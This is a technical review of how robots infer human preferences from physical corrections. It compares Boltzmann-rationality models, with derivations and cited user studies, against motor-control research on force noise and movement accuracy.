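# Boltzmann rationality and motor-control models as ways to interpret physical corrections to robots

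## How a robot learns from a push

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies robots people touch while the robots are working. A person who dislikes what a robot arm is doing can reach out and move it. Such a *physical correction* (a push, pull or twist that changes what the robot is doing in the middle of a task) also carries information, since the person presumably had a reason for it. To use that information, the robot needs a *human model*, which assigns a probability to each possible correction given what the person wants. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better corrections with exponentially higher probability. Neuroscientists who study movement use different models, in which movements are noisy and tiring and sensory feedback is delayed. It is an open question whether those models explain pushes on a robot better, and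 how using them would change the robot's conclusions about the person.

### A cup too high above the table

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm would get the mug there without help, but it carries the mug higher above the table than the person likes, so the person pushes the arm down.

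The arm could resist the push. Its controller would treat the push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and the motors would work against it to keep the arm on its planned path. This makes sense if the plan is right and the person bumped into the arm by accident.

The arm could also yield for a while. In 1985 the engineer Neville Hogan proposed *impedance control*, now the most common scheme for robots that people touch. The arm behaves as if it were tied by a spring and a damper to a point moving along the planned path. When the person pushes down, the arm gives way, but it pushes back harder the further it moves from the path. The designer chooses the stiffness and damping, so the same arm can feel soft or firm. This is fast and keeps the person safe, but Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), an account by researchers behind the mug example, points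 out that the robot returns to its old plan when the person lets go. The mug rises to its old height, so the person has to hold the arm down for the whole trip or keep pushing it back down.

Alternatively, the robot could learn from the push. It chose its path because that path scored best on its objective, the formula it uses to rank ways of doing the task. If the person had to step in, the objective was probably wrong. So the robot revises the objective during the push and replans the rest of its path to run lower. It still follows the new path by impedance control, so the arm continues to give way when pushed.

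In the study that Robohub reports, ten people tried a robot that learned from their pushes and one that used plain impedance control. A real arm started each of three household tasks with a wrong objective, which made it tilt a cup, move too far above a table, or pass over a laptop. When the robot learned from the pushes, it did the tasks better, and people pushed less hard and for less time. The study did not compare human models, so a robot using a different model might have learned more from the same pushes or made fewer mistakes.

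### From a push to a set of weights

In this line of work, the robot revises its estimate of the person's objective, which is built from *features*. These are measurable aspects of a trajectory, such as the height of the mug above the table, the tilt of the mug, and its distance from the person. Each feature has a *weight*, a number representing how much the person cares about it. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A robot with the right weights could work out the path the person would like best. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot must estimate them from what the person does, a process called *reward inference*.

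Losey and colleagues prefer learning a reward to simply storing the lower path, because a reward generalises within the task. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that updates its weight on distance to tables will also pass closer to a second one, whereas a stored path contains no information about the second table.

The estimate follows Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, written θ, and revises those probabilities after the push:

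$$P(\theta \mid \text{push}) \;\propto\; P(\text{push} \mid \theta)\; P(\theta)$$

Here P(θ) is the robot's belief before the push. P(push | θ) is the human model, which gives how likely a person with weights θ would be to push in this way at this moment. It determines how the robot interprets the push. The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A made-up example shows how much the robot's conclusion depends on its human model. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the person wants the mug low or that the person doesn't care about height, and gives each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that, under its human model, someone who wants the mug low would push down now with probability 0.6, and someone who doesn't care would do so with probability 0.1. After a downward push, the robot is 86% sure that the person wants the mug low. If the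 model instead gives people who don't care about height a 0.4 probability of pushing down, perhaps because they lean on the arm or try to steady the mug, the same push leaves the robot only 60% sure. If both kinds of person are equally likely to push down, the robot stays at 50% and learns nothing. Losey and colleagues make the general point that a human model that gives every push the same probability, whatever the person wants, treats pushes as random disturbances. A robot that ignores pushes is therefore implicitly using a human model of this kind.

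A robot can't run this full calculation for every possible set of weights while someone is leaning on its arm. Losey and colleagues need answers within milliseconds to seconds, so their robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights and works with whole paths. It measures the force and bends its planned path smoothly around the point of contact to guess the path the person had in mind. Then it compares the features of the bent path with those of the original and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference. In the mug example, the bent path runs closer to the table, so the weight on closeness to the table goes up.

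But the bent path usually differs in other ways as well. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe a person dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, its posture and the length of its path. Any of these could be the reason for the correction, so a robot can fit it perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. In one of their tests, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. None of the learning methods they tried could work this out from the robot's movements alone. One came close when the robot's motion stayed fixed and the laptop moved instead. The researchers made these examples themselves, so the test shows what the data can reveal but leaves open how ordinary users behave. Similarly, a downward push on the mug may tilt it a little. If the robot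 then changes its estimate of how much the person cares about tilt, this is called *unintended learning*.

### Pushing, guiding and taking over

People also teach robots through *kinesthetic teaching*, in which a person shows the robot a movement by guiding its arm. This looks like a correction but should be interpreted differently. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the joints go slack, the motors do little more than cancel gravity, and the robot records while the teacher leads its arm through the task. The study's 16 participants taught an arm to restock a shop shelf by lifting a carton out of a box, setting it down, grasping it again from the side and placing it on the shelf. Guiding an arm this way is tiring, and Ajanović and colleagues note that the quality of demonstrations often drops as teachers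 tire. Their system also accepts corrections. If its sensors register an outside force while the arm is running on its own, it starts recording, and a short nudge back to a familiar state is enough for it to continue.

Demonstrations and corrections give different kinds of evidence for reward inference. A person produces the whole movement in a demonstration but changes only part of the robot's movement in a correction, so the robot has to interpret the push relative to its own plan. The person also has to move an arm that is already in motion and, under impedance control, resists the push.

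When a person takes over by remote control, their commands from a joystick, a 3D mouse or a second arm replace the robot's. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compliant Residual DAgger* that the force on the object may jump at the handover, because the operator can't instantly reproduce the force the robot was applying, and that the operator can no longer sense what the robot was about to do. They instead put a handle on the arm and leave the robot's program running, so that the person's push adds to the robot's motion. The arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, shifts it by about a centimetre, and the person can feel how large the correction is.

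The categories can overlap. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes a system built at the chip company NVIDIA in which the operator holds a button to pause the robot's program and then guides the arm by hand. The operator touches the robot, as in a correction, but the robot is not carrying out a plan at the time. A model of how human arms produce force should apply most directly when a person moves the robot by hand. With a joystick, the operator's muscles work against the joystick, and the robot receives only the resulting command.

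### What current systems do with corrections

Many recent robot-learning systems use human corrections to train a *policy*, the program that turns camera images and joint readings into movements, without inferring a reward from them. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Experts stepped in by remote control when it went wrong. The reward came from labels recording whether each attempt had succeeded, and the training procedure marked every human correction as a good action. They call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions", but concede that even experts can't guarantee interventions of consistent quality. Xu and colleagues use pushes on their handle to train a small add-on policy. About 50 episodes with corrections raised success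 rates by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping up books on a shelf and fitting a belt onto pulleys. Johannsmeier and Narang store hand-guided movements as training data and take the reward from a separate program that recognises success. In their tests, with one trained operator, guiding by hand cut the number of interventions by 34% to 64% compared with a 3D mouse. In *ReDex* (2026), the operator moves the individual fingers of a robot hand while the policy runs, and the system records the motion and the fingertip forces.

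Three papers from 2026 challenge the assumption that corrections are expert advice. *ROVE*, on humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot and found that their corrections were often worse than ordinary demonstrations and tended to come after progress had stalled for a while. Their learner uses corrections as hints about where to explore. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues estimate how consistent the corrections are along each dimension of movement. Their policy follows the corrections closely where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% for a rival method with the same amount of data.

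That may be all a robot needs to get a plug into a socket. To infer a reward, though, the robot has to work out why the corrections vary. A person may push the mug sideways by a different amount each time because its sideways position doesn't matter to them, or because it does matter but their arm isn't precise in that direction. The data could look the same in both cases, but the right reward weights would be quite different.

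Some researchers, including Ngui and colleagues, still try to recover what the person values. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) does this too, using 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm. The method assumes only that each correction produced a better movement than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse until the person stepped in. From this it could infer where the person wanted an object to go, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

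### Why a misread push matters

Pushing a robot is about the most direct way to control it, and it takes no programming. Under plain impedance control, a misunderstanding ends when the person lets go, but a robot that learns from the push keeps the misunderstanding in its weights and acts on it for the rest of the task. If it takes a downward push as a sign that the person doesn't mind a tilted mug, it may spill the coffee after the person lets go. The person can push again, but the robot will interpret that push through the same faulty model of human behavior. A misread correction therefore weakens the person's control over the robot, even though the robot responds to every push.

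Research on reward inference in general suggests how bad this can get. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options the person had. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the option that is worst under their true reward, and so moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person is irrational with robots that always assume Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead, and the Boltzmann robot infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good. A robot could make the same mistake with the mug if someone stops pushing because the arm is heavy and the robot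 infers that the mug is now at the right height.

These results come from simulated choices and simulated driving, so they don't show how large the error is for pushes on a real arm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary can choose small errors in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for physical corrections, a more accurate model of how people push would lower the maximum error in the robot's estimate of what they want.

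## The Boltzmann model of a correction

Boltzmann rationality borrows a formula from statistical physics. Applied to people, it makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\text{option}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$$

The *rationality coefficient*, β, sets how strongly people favour better options. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. If one push is worth one unit of reward more than another, a person with a β of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better push as the worse one. With a β of 3, they are about 20 times as likely.

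Applying the Boltzmann model to a push on a robot requires a derivation, because the robot measures torques at its joints but has to infer feature weights. Losey and colleagues give the standard one. It starts with a penalty on the person's effort, but the rule the robot ends up using has no such penalty.

### From a torque to a change in the weights

The derivation begins with the reward at each moment of the task:

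$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_r, u_h) \;-\; \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

The first term is the sum of the features φ, weighted by θ. The features can depend on the arm's position and velocity (x), the torques from the robot's motors (u_r) and the torques that the person's push produces at the robot's joints (u_h). The second term is the *effort cost*. It grows with the square of the person's torque, so pushing twice as hard quadruples it. The constant λ sets how much effort matters compared with the task. Losey and colleagues note that effort could have been another feature, but they write it separately to stress that the robot shouldn't rely on the person's help.

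A push also changes what happens later, so the robot can't judge it by the reward at that instant. It needs the total reward from now on, which reinforcement-learning researchers call Q. Here Q assumes that the robot will behave perfectly after the push, as if it had just learned the person's true weights. The probability of a push is then

$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r+u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r+\tilde u_h;\,\theta)}\, d\tilde u_h}$$

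This formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 and adjusting the scale of the rewards instead. The denominator, or *normaliser*, adds up the numerator over every push the person could have made, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Calculating Q means solving a planning problem for every candidate set of weights, which is why the robot works with whole paths instead. Losey and colleagues bend its planned path, ξ_r, with this formula:

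$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

U_h holds the person's torque at the present moment and zeros at all other times. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so a push on one point also moves nearby points while the start and goal stay fixed. The designer chooses μ, which sets how far the path bends for a given torque. The result, ξ_h, is called the "intended trajectory", but the same torque bends the path by the same amount regardless of the person's strength or fatigue.

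In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. When the robot simply followed the bent path, each push changed the path only locally, and the changes built up slowly. The robot avoided the laptop without help after four corrections when it learned a reward from the same bent paths.

To learn a reward, the robot needs the probability of the bent path. This has the same form as before, with the reward of the whole path, R, in place of Q:

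$$P(\text{bent path} \mid \theta) \approx \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,\exp\!\left(R(\xi_h;\theta)-\lambda\lVert \xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

Effort now appears as the distance between the bent path and the planned one, because a harder push bends the path further. The normaliser, Z(θ), adds up the same exponential over all possible paths, so the robot can't compute it directly either. Losey and colleagues approximate it, add a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights, and look for the most probable weights. This gives the update rule:

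$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α is the learning rate. If α is 2 and closeness to the table totals 0.3 along the planned path and 0.5 along the bent path, the weight on closeness rises by 0.4.

### Where the effort cost goes

The model includes effort in the reward and in the probability of the bent path, but λ disappears in the last step and so doesn't appear in the update rule. Losey and colleagues explain that the effort terms drop out because the penalty doesn't explicitly depend on θ. That is true of the numerator, where a push of a given size carries the same penalty whatever the person wants. But the normaliser reflects how hard a person with weights θ would be expected to push, which depends on both what they want and the penalty for pushing. The penalty disappears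 because the approximation replaces the normaliser with the reward of the robot's own plan, a path on which nobody pushes.

A one-dimensional example shows what this does. Suppose a person wants the mug to be d centimetres lower, and measure the push u by how far it moves the mug. The person dislikes being off target, with weight w, and dislikes effort, with weight c, so they try to minimise

$$w(d-u)^2 + cu^2$$

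Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a push is proportional to the exponential of minus β times this cost. Completing the square turns the cost into

$$(w+c)\left(u-\frac{wd}{w+c}\right)^2 + \frac{wc}{w+c}\,d^2$$

Only the first part depends on u. The pushes therefore follow a normal distribution with mean wd/(w+c) and variance 1/(2β(w+c)). On average the person stops short of what they want, because the last bit of improvement isn't worth the exertion. If w is 2 and c is 1, a person who wants the mug 12 centimetres lower will push it down by 8 centimetres on average.

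A robot that uses the exact model can undo this. The value of d that makes the observed push most likely is

$$\hat d = u\left(1+\frac{c}{w}\right)$$

For a push of 8 centimetres, this gives 12, which is right.

The approximation gives a different result. The robot's plan corresponds to u = 0, where the cost is wd². Putting this value in place of the exact normaliser gives

$$\log P(u \mid d) \approx \beta\left(2wud - (w+c)u^2\right)$$

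The effort weight c now appears only in a term without d, so it lowers the score of every candidate d by the same amount and can't affect which one scores highest. The expression also keeps rising as d grows, so without a prior, any downward push would be evidence that the person wants the mug infinitely low. With a bell-shaped prior centered on zero with variance s², the best estimate is 2βws²u, which is the push u multiplied by a constant that does not contain c.

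Losing the factor 1 + c/w may do little harm in one dimension, because a designer who adjusts the learning rate until the robot responds well in effect restores it. Losey and colleagues did something similar in a simulation that compared their rule with a fuller Bayesian calculation. They chose α so that the first update from each method would match when the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model. Normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was then 0.55 for the fuller method and 0.62 for their rule. The difference is small, but the simulation used a point robot moving on a plane, and the fuller method considered only two possible values of a single weight.

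A fixed learning rate gives wrong estimates when the cost of effort changes. Suppose the person in the mug example gets tired and c rises from 1 to 2. They still want the mug 12 centimetres lower, but now they push it down by only 6. A robot tuned to multiply pushes by 1.5 estimates that they want it 9 centimetres lower. The same error occurs if pushing is harder in one direction than another, since the rule uses the same α for every direction. The person can push again if the mug is still too high, but that takes more effort.

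Other approximations keep the effort cost. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) also replaces the normaliser with something easier to calculate, but it uses the slope and curvature of the reward at the action the person took. A candidate reward then scores well if the person couldn't have gained much by acting slightly differently. For the mug, the benefit of pushing a little further, which is proportional to w(d − u), must balance the extra effort, which is proportional to cu. Solving for d gives u(1 + c/w) again.

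*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) compares the person's corrections with the best ones they could have made under each candidate reward. Finding the best corrections is slow, so the robot does it beforehand for a sample of rewards and stores the answers. The calculation still includes the person's effort. People don't usually exert themselves unnecessarily, so a candidate reward becomes less likely if it would have made some of the person's pushes unnecessary.

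Li and colleagues tested this with nine people and two robot arms that carried a bag of groceries between them. The robots had to infer which of three rewards the person had been told to teach. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 31% when they treated each correction as a separate event and 53% when they used only the final path. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. It isn't clear that effort had much to do with the improvement, because the method also considers the corrections together, and Li and colleagues credit that change. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so they had to squeeze or stretch the bag a little before they could put it right, and a robot that used only the first push inferred that they didn't care about the bag.

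### What the model takes for granted

The mug example also shows that the Boltzmann model makes predictions about people that physiologists can check. The variance of the pushes is 1/(2β(w+c)), which depends only on the reward and β, not on the size of the push. A person who nudges the mug should therefore be exactly as variable, in centimetres, as one who shoves it across the table. The formula also has no term for an unsteady hand. If someone's pushes vary a lot from side to side and very little up and down, then under the model this difference can only come from what the person wants. Since β and c are the same in both directions, w must be smaller sideways, and the robot concludes that the person cares less about the mug's sideways position. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues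 (2020) let the robot estimate β from the push, but β is still one number for all directions.

If tiredness raises c, the variance goes down, so the formula also makes the odd prediction that a tired person will push less far but more consistently.

The effort penalty depends only on the overall size of the torques at the robot's joints. The same force from the hand can produce different torques depending on how the robot's arm is bent, so the model may still penalize pushes in some directions more than others. These differences come from the robot's geometry. The penalty doesn't represent the person's own arm, so leaning on the robot with body weight and lifting it at full stretch count as the same effort if they produce torques of the same size.

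The model also excludes errors that consistently go one way. In each direction, the average push is a fixed fraction of what the person wants. In the model, someone who wants the mug lower but not moved sideways will push straight down on average, because sideways errors cancel out over many pushes. Losey and colleagues had doubts about this, so they also tried a version of the rule that changes only one feature weight at a time.

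### The first user study

The ten-person study that compared learning with impedance control was the first of two in the paper by Losey and colleagues. The participants were members of the University of California, Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used the robot, a seven-jointed Kinova arm. After a practice task, they did each of the three household tasks twice with the learning robot and twice with plain impedance control. Only the participants would have known their own preferences, so the researchers chose the objective for them. They showed each person the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

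The robot took 15 seconds to complete its path. The advantage of learning was clearest for force (F = 86.29) and contact time (F = 75.52), and less clear for how close the robot came to the desired behaviour (F = 21.85). F compares the difference between the two robots with the variation that difference doesn't explain, so larger values mean a clearer difference. For all three results, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.0001. People improved slightly on a second attempt with impedance control but not with the learning robot, perhaps because they get used to impedance control more easily.

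The participants also noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale, they gave the robot an average of 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without for how well it understood what they wanted, and 4.8 and 1.8 for how well it collaborated. However, they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One person remarked that after a hard enough push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

These are large effects for such a small study, and they are good evidence for treating pushes as information. They are much weaker evidence for the Boltzmann model. In each task the robot had only one weight to learn, so it couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature. It only had to change the weight in the right direction by a reasonable amount, which it could have done with many other human models. The researchers also told participants to interact as little as possible, which partly explains their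 reluctance to push, so the study can't show how much people would avoid effort without that instruction.

### Why an exponential?

Losey and colleagues justify the Boltzmann form by noting that cognitive scientists already used it to model human behaviour and that it follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a robot knows only how good someone's pushes are on average. Many probability distributions would fit that average. The principle is to choose the most random of them, because any other would include an assumption that the robot has no evidence for. The chosen distribution is always an exponential of the reward, and the average determines β. The closer people come to the best possible push, the higher β must be.

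This is a sensible way to deal with ignorance, but the argument for it depends on the robot knowing only an average. If experiments show that hard pushes vary more than gentle ones, the same principle requires including that fact, and the result will generally no longer be the plain Boltzmann model.

There is also an argument from axioms, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a recent version. Suppose that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose also that better options are always more likely. Now take three options, where the first is one unit better than the second and the second is one unit better than the third. If the odds for a one-unit difference are 3 to 1, the odds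 of the first over the third must be 9 to 1, because odds multiply. A three-unit difference gives 27 to 1, and so on. Writing ψ for the odds, this means

$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = e^{βd} with β above zero. Anyone who accepts both assumptions for three or more options is therefore committed to the Boltzmann form.

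This argument gives only limited support to the model of a push. Luce wanted to describe human choices, but Pitis uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, not as evidence about people. The axioms also don't determine β. The proof covers a finite list of actions, whereas a push can have any strength and direction. Pitis suggests that the argument could extend to continuous actions, but only if the designer first decides what counts as spreading probability evenly over them. For a push, that could mean giving equal probability to equal differences in force, so that the range from 5 to 10 newtons gets the same probability as 20 to 25, or to equal percentage increases, so that it gets the same probability as 20 to 40. The two choices lead to different predictions from the same reward, and the axioms don't favour either.

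Several other derivations arrive at the same formula. One that Pitis describes assumes that people misjudge the value of each option by a random amount and then take whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions another, in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best. These derivations all describe how people choose, but a person whose arm shakes may choose the right push and fail to carry it out. Nothing in the derivations suggests that this kind of error should depend on reward.

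Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that random noise can't represent. Their examples come from psychology and include the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. An arm that always drifts towards the body would be a physical equivalent.

### Too many similar paths

The assumption about irrelevant alternatives causes problems when some options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right are equally good, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If there are two more paths on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the model has four equally good options and the probability of going left drops to 25%, although nothing about the left path has changed. Economists call this the red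 bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a different colour shouldn't make people more likely to take the bus.

A robot's possible paths form a continuum, so near-duplicates are everywhere, and there are more of them in some regions than in others. Few paths squeeze between two obstacles, for instance, and many cross open space. Bobu and colleagues therefore divide the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how many other paths have similar features:

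$$p(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi),\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

Here s is a similarity score, which is highest when two paths have the same features and falls as their features differ more. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

They tested the idea online with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path on a grid, and 47.5% went left. Another group had the same choice plus two extra paths on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the gap between the Boltzmann prediction and the result is six or seven people. Neither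 model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two.

The difference also affects what a robot learns. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model learns too little when a person shows it a path with many similar alternatives, because having so many already makes a path of that kind likely, and it learns too much from a path with few. This holds only if people choose as LESS predicts. In simulations with 1,200 sets of paths from each model, the robot inferred the reward better when it assumed the model that had generated the paths.

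The results on a real arm were mixed. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug. The robot could compare each demonstration only with a random sample of other possible paths, so Bobu and colleagues checked whether it reached the same conclusion with different samples. In the task where the mug had to avoid a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When the robot learned from all twelve people at once, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers couldn't measure whether either model's conclusions were accurate because they didn't know the participants' true rewards.

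The objection matters for pushes only in limited cases. The update rule of Losey and colleagues compares only the bent path and the planned one. The approximation that removes effort also removes all the alternatives, so it makes no difference how many of them are alike. The two models also agree in the one-dimensional example as long as the mug can move freely, because every position then has equally many similar ones around it. They differ near a limit such as the table top, but this affects only robots that compare a push with its alternatives. If people choose as LESS predicts, a Boltzmann robot of this kind would treat a push that takes the mug right down to the table as stronger evidence than it is. Both models treat the path as something the person selects, so a push that goes further than the person meant it to would mislead a robot using either one.

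## Noise in human force and movement

A person who wants the mug 12 centimetres lower may push it down by only 10. Under the Boltzmann model, the shortfall comes from a penalty on effort and from random choice. But the person may have meant to push it the full 12 centimetres and missed. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, in *Noise in the nervous system*, define noise as random or unpredictable fluctuations that are not part of a signal. *Motor noise* is the random part of the difference between the movement someone means to make and the movement their body makes.

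The same 10 centimetres could have other causes. The person may have chosen a slightly worse push, which β describes, or their arm may tend to stop short, which is a bias. They may also be sitting at an angle that makes the mug look closer to the table than it is, and have pushed it exactly as far as they thought necessary. Averaging many pushes doesn't reduce a bias or a misjudgement caused by where the person sits. Random choice and motor noise do average out, so they are easy to confuse with each other. But in the Boltzmann model, the spread of choices depends on how much reward is at stake, while motor noise depends on nerves and muscles.

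People also allow for their own noise when they choose a movement. Landy, Trommershäuser and Daw (2012), in *Dynamic estimation of task-relevant variance in movement under risk*, studied people reaching towards a display on which some regions earned rewards and others brought penalties. When the variability increased, people adjusted their planned movements to get the best result on average. Someone with unsteady hands might therefore keep a mug well above the table to avoid hitting it, and a robot that ignored noise would conclude that they prefer the mug higher.

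### Why harder pushes vary more

A muscle contains many *motor units*, each a nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it controls. Every time the cell fires, its fibres twitch. A steady pull is the sum of many twitches at irregular times, so it always wavers a little. To pull harder, the nervous system makes the active units fire faster and brings in more of them, starting with the weakest. The units that join last twitch hardest, so their irregular timing makes the force waver most. On this account, the result is *signal-dependent noise*, random error that grows with the size of the motor command.

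*Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production* (Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert, 2002) measured how much thumb force varied in five people. A splint held the hand still while each person straightened the tip of the thumb against a force sensor, at 20% to 70% of their maximum force. A cursor on a screen guided them to the target force, then disappeared, and they tried to hold that force for four more seconds. Over this range, the standard deviation of the force grew roughly in proportion to the force. The average slope on a logarithmic plot was 1.05, where 1 would be exact proportionality. Extending the fitted lines to maximum force gave an average standard deviation of 2.34% of that maximum, or about 0.3 newtons for a typical maximum of 12.7 newtons.

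The slope varied widely between individuals, from 0.62 to 1.86. Doubling the force multiplied the standard deviation by about 1.5 for the person with the lowest slope and by more than 3.5 for the person with the highest. Five people are too few to show which is more typical.

Jones and colleagues also used electrical pulses to make the same muscle contract while people relaxed with their eyes closed. Variability no longer increased with force, so the increase doesn't come from the contraction itself. They then simulated a muscle with 120 motor units. Variability was close to proportional to force when the units joined in order of strength. When the units were all equally strong, or joined in random order, variability grew only with about the square root of force. Independent errors usually have this effect because they partly cancel. For example, four equal units produce four times the force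 of one but only twice the variability.

Earlier experiments, including one by Slifkin and Newell in 1999, had also found that variability rises with force, but the relationship isn't always linear. When young adults held a force for an extended period, the standard deviation rose exponentially with the level of force, and force was steadiest relative to its size in the middle of the range. Variability also isn't proportional to force when the force is weak. Jones and colleagues cite measurements of a muscle that moves the index finger sideways, in which variability was a larger percentage of force at low forces and levelled off at 2% to 5% once the force reached about a tenth of the maximum.

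The size of the noise relative to the force also depends on the muscle. Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004), in *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number*, tested the thumb, index finger, wrist and elbow of six people at 5% to 55% of maximum torque. Torque varied by a smaller percentage at stronger joints, so a strong muscle can produce a given force more accurately than a weak one. Simulations suggested that this is because strong muscles have more motor units. For example, the index-finger muscle has about 119 and the biceps about 440.

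These results make it hard to choose one noise percentage for pushes on a robot. Ten newtons is near the limit for a thumb tip but only a small fraction of the force the whole arm can produce. A gentle push with the arm may therefore fall in the low range, where noise is not proportional to force.

### A dispute about the cause

Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021), in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, reject the motor-unit explanation. They argue that the simulation Jones and colleagues used leaves out important physiology. When a unit fires faster, its twitches merge into a smoother pull, and the tendon smooths the force further. Nagamori and colleagues added both effects to a model of a shin muscle. The model's force variability no longer grew steadily with force, and at every force level it was smaller than the variability measured in 11 people.

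Researchers attribute most of the remaining variability to how the nervous system controls force. Feedback arrives late, so people keep overcorrecting slightly, and the force rises and falls about once or twice a second. The brain's drive to the muscle also fluctuates slowly. These fluctuations affect many motor units at once, so the units' errors don't cancel. According to *Control of motor output during steady submaximal contractions*, irregular firing of motor units matters most at low forces and shared slow fluctuations matter over most of the force range, although measurements show a lot of overlap.

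This dispute is about the source of the variability and doesn't invalidate the measurements of Jones and colleagues. But Nagamori and colleagues cite one result that counts against simple signal-dependent noise. When people try to hold a force steady without visual feedback, the force drifts, sometimes falling by as much as 20% of maximum. The variability around the drifting force stays the same, whereas noise that depended only on the current force would shrink as the force fell.

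The cause of the variability matters to a robot designer because a fixed property of muscle would stay the same from task to task, whereas variability that comes from control would change with what the person can see and is trying to do. The drift has a predictable direction, so it is a bias, and Jones and colleagues removed it before calculating the standard deviation. A person who leans on a robot for several seconds may ease off without noticing, and the robot may wrongly infer that they are nearly satisfied.

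### Speed, accuracy and smoothness

If noise grows with force, fast movements should be less accurate, because they take more force. Suppose a hand moves a distance D in time T, and treat it as a simple mass. The force it needs is proportional to D/T². Suppose also that the force contains random errors that change from moment to moment. Adding up their effects gives the standard deviation σ of the place where the hand stops:

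$$\text{constant noise: } \sigma \propto T^{3/2} \qquad\qquad \text{signal-dependent noise: } \sigma \propto \frac{D}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With constant noise, halving the movement time would make the error about 2.8 times smaller, because the noise would have less time to push the hand off course. With signal-dependent noise, halving the time makes the error about 1.4 times larger.

Real people slow down to be accurate. The psychologist Paul Fitts showed this in 1954, and his result is now known as Fitts's law:

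$$T = a + b\,\log_2\frac{2D}{W}$$

W is the width of the target, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Doubling the distance adds as much time as halving the target's width. The simple mass model reproduces the direction of the trade-off but not its logarithmic form.

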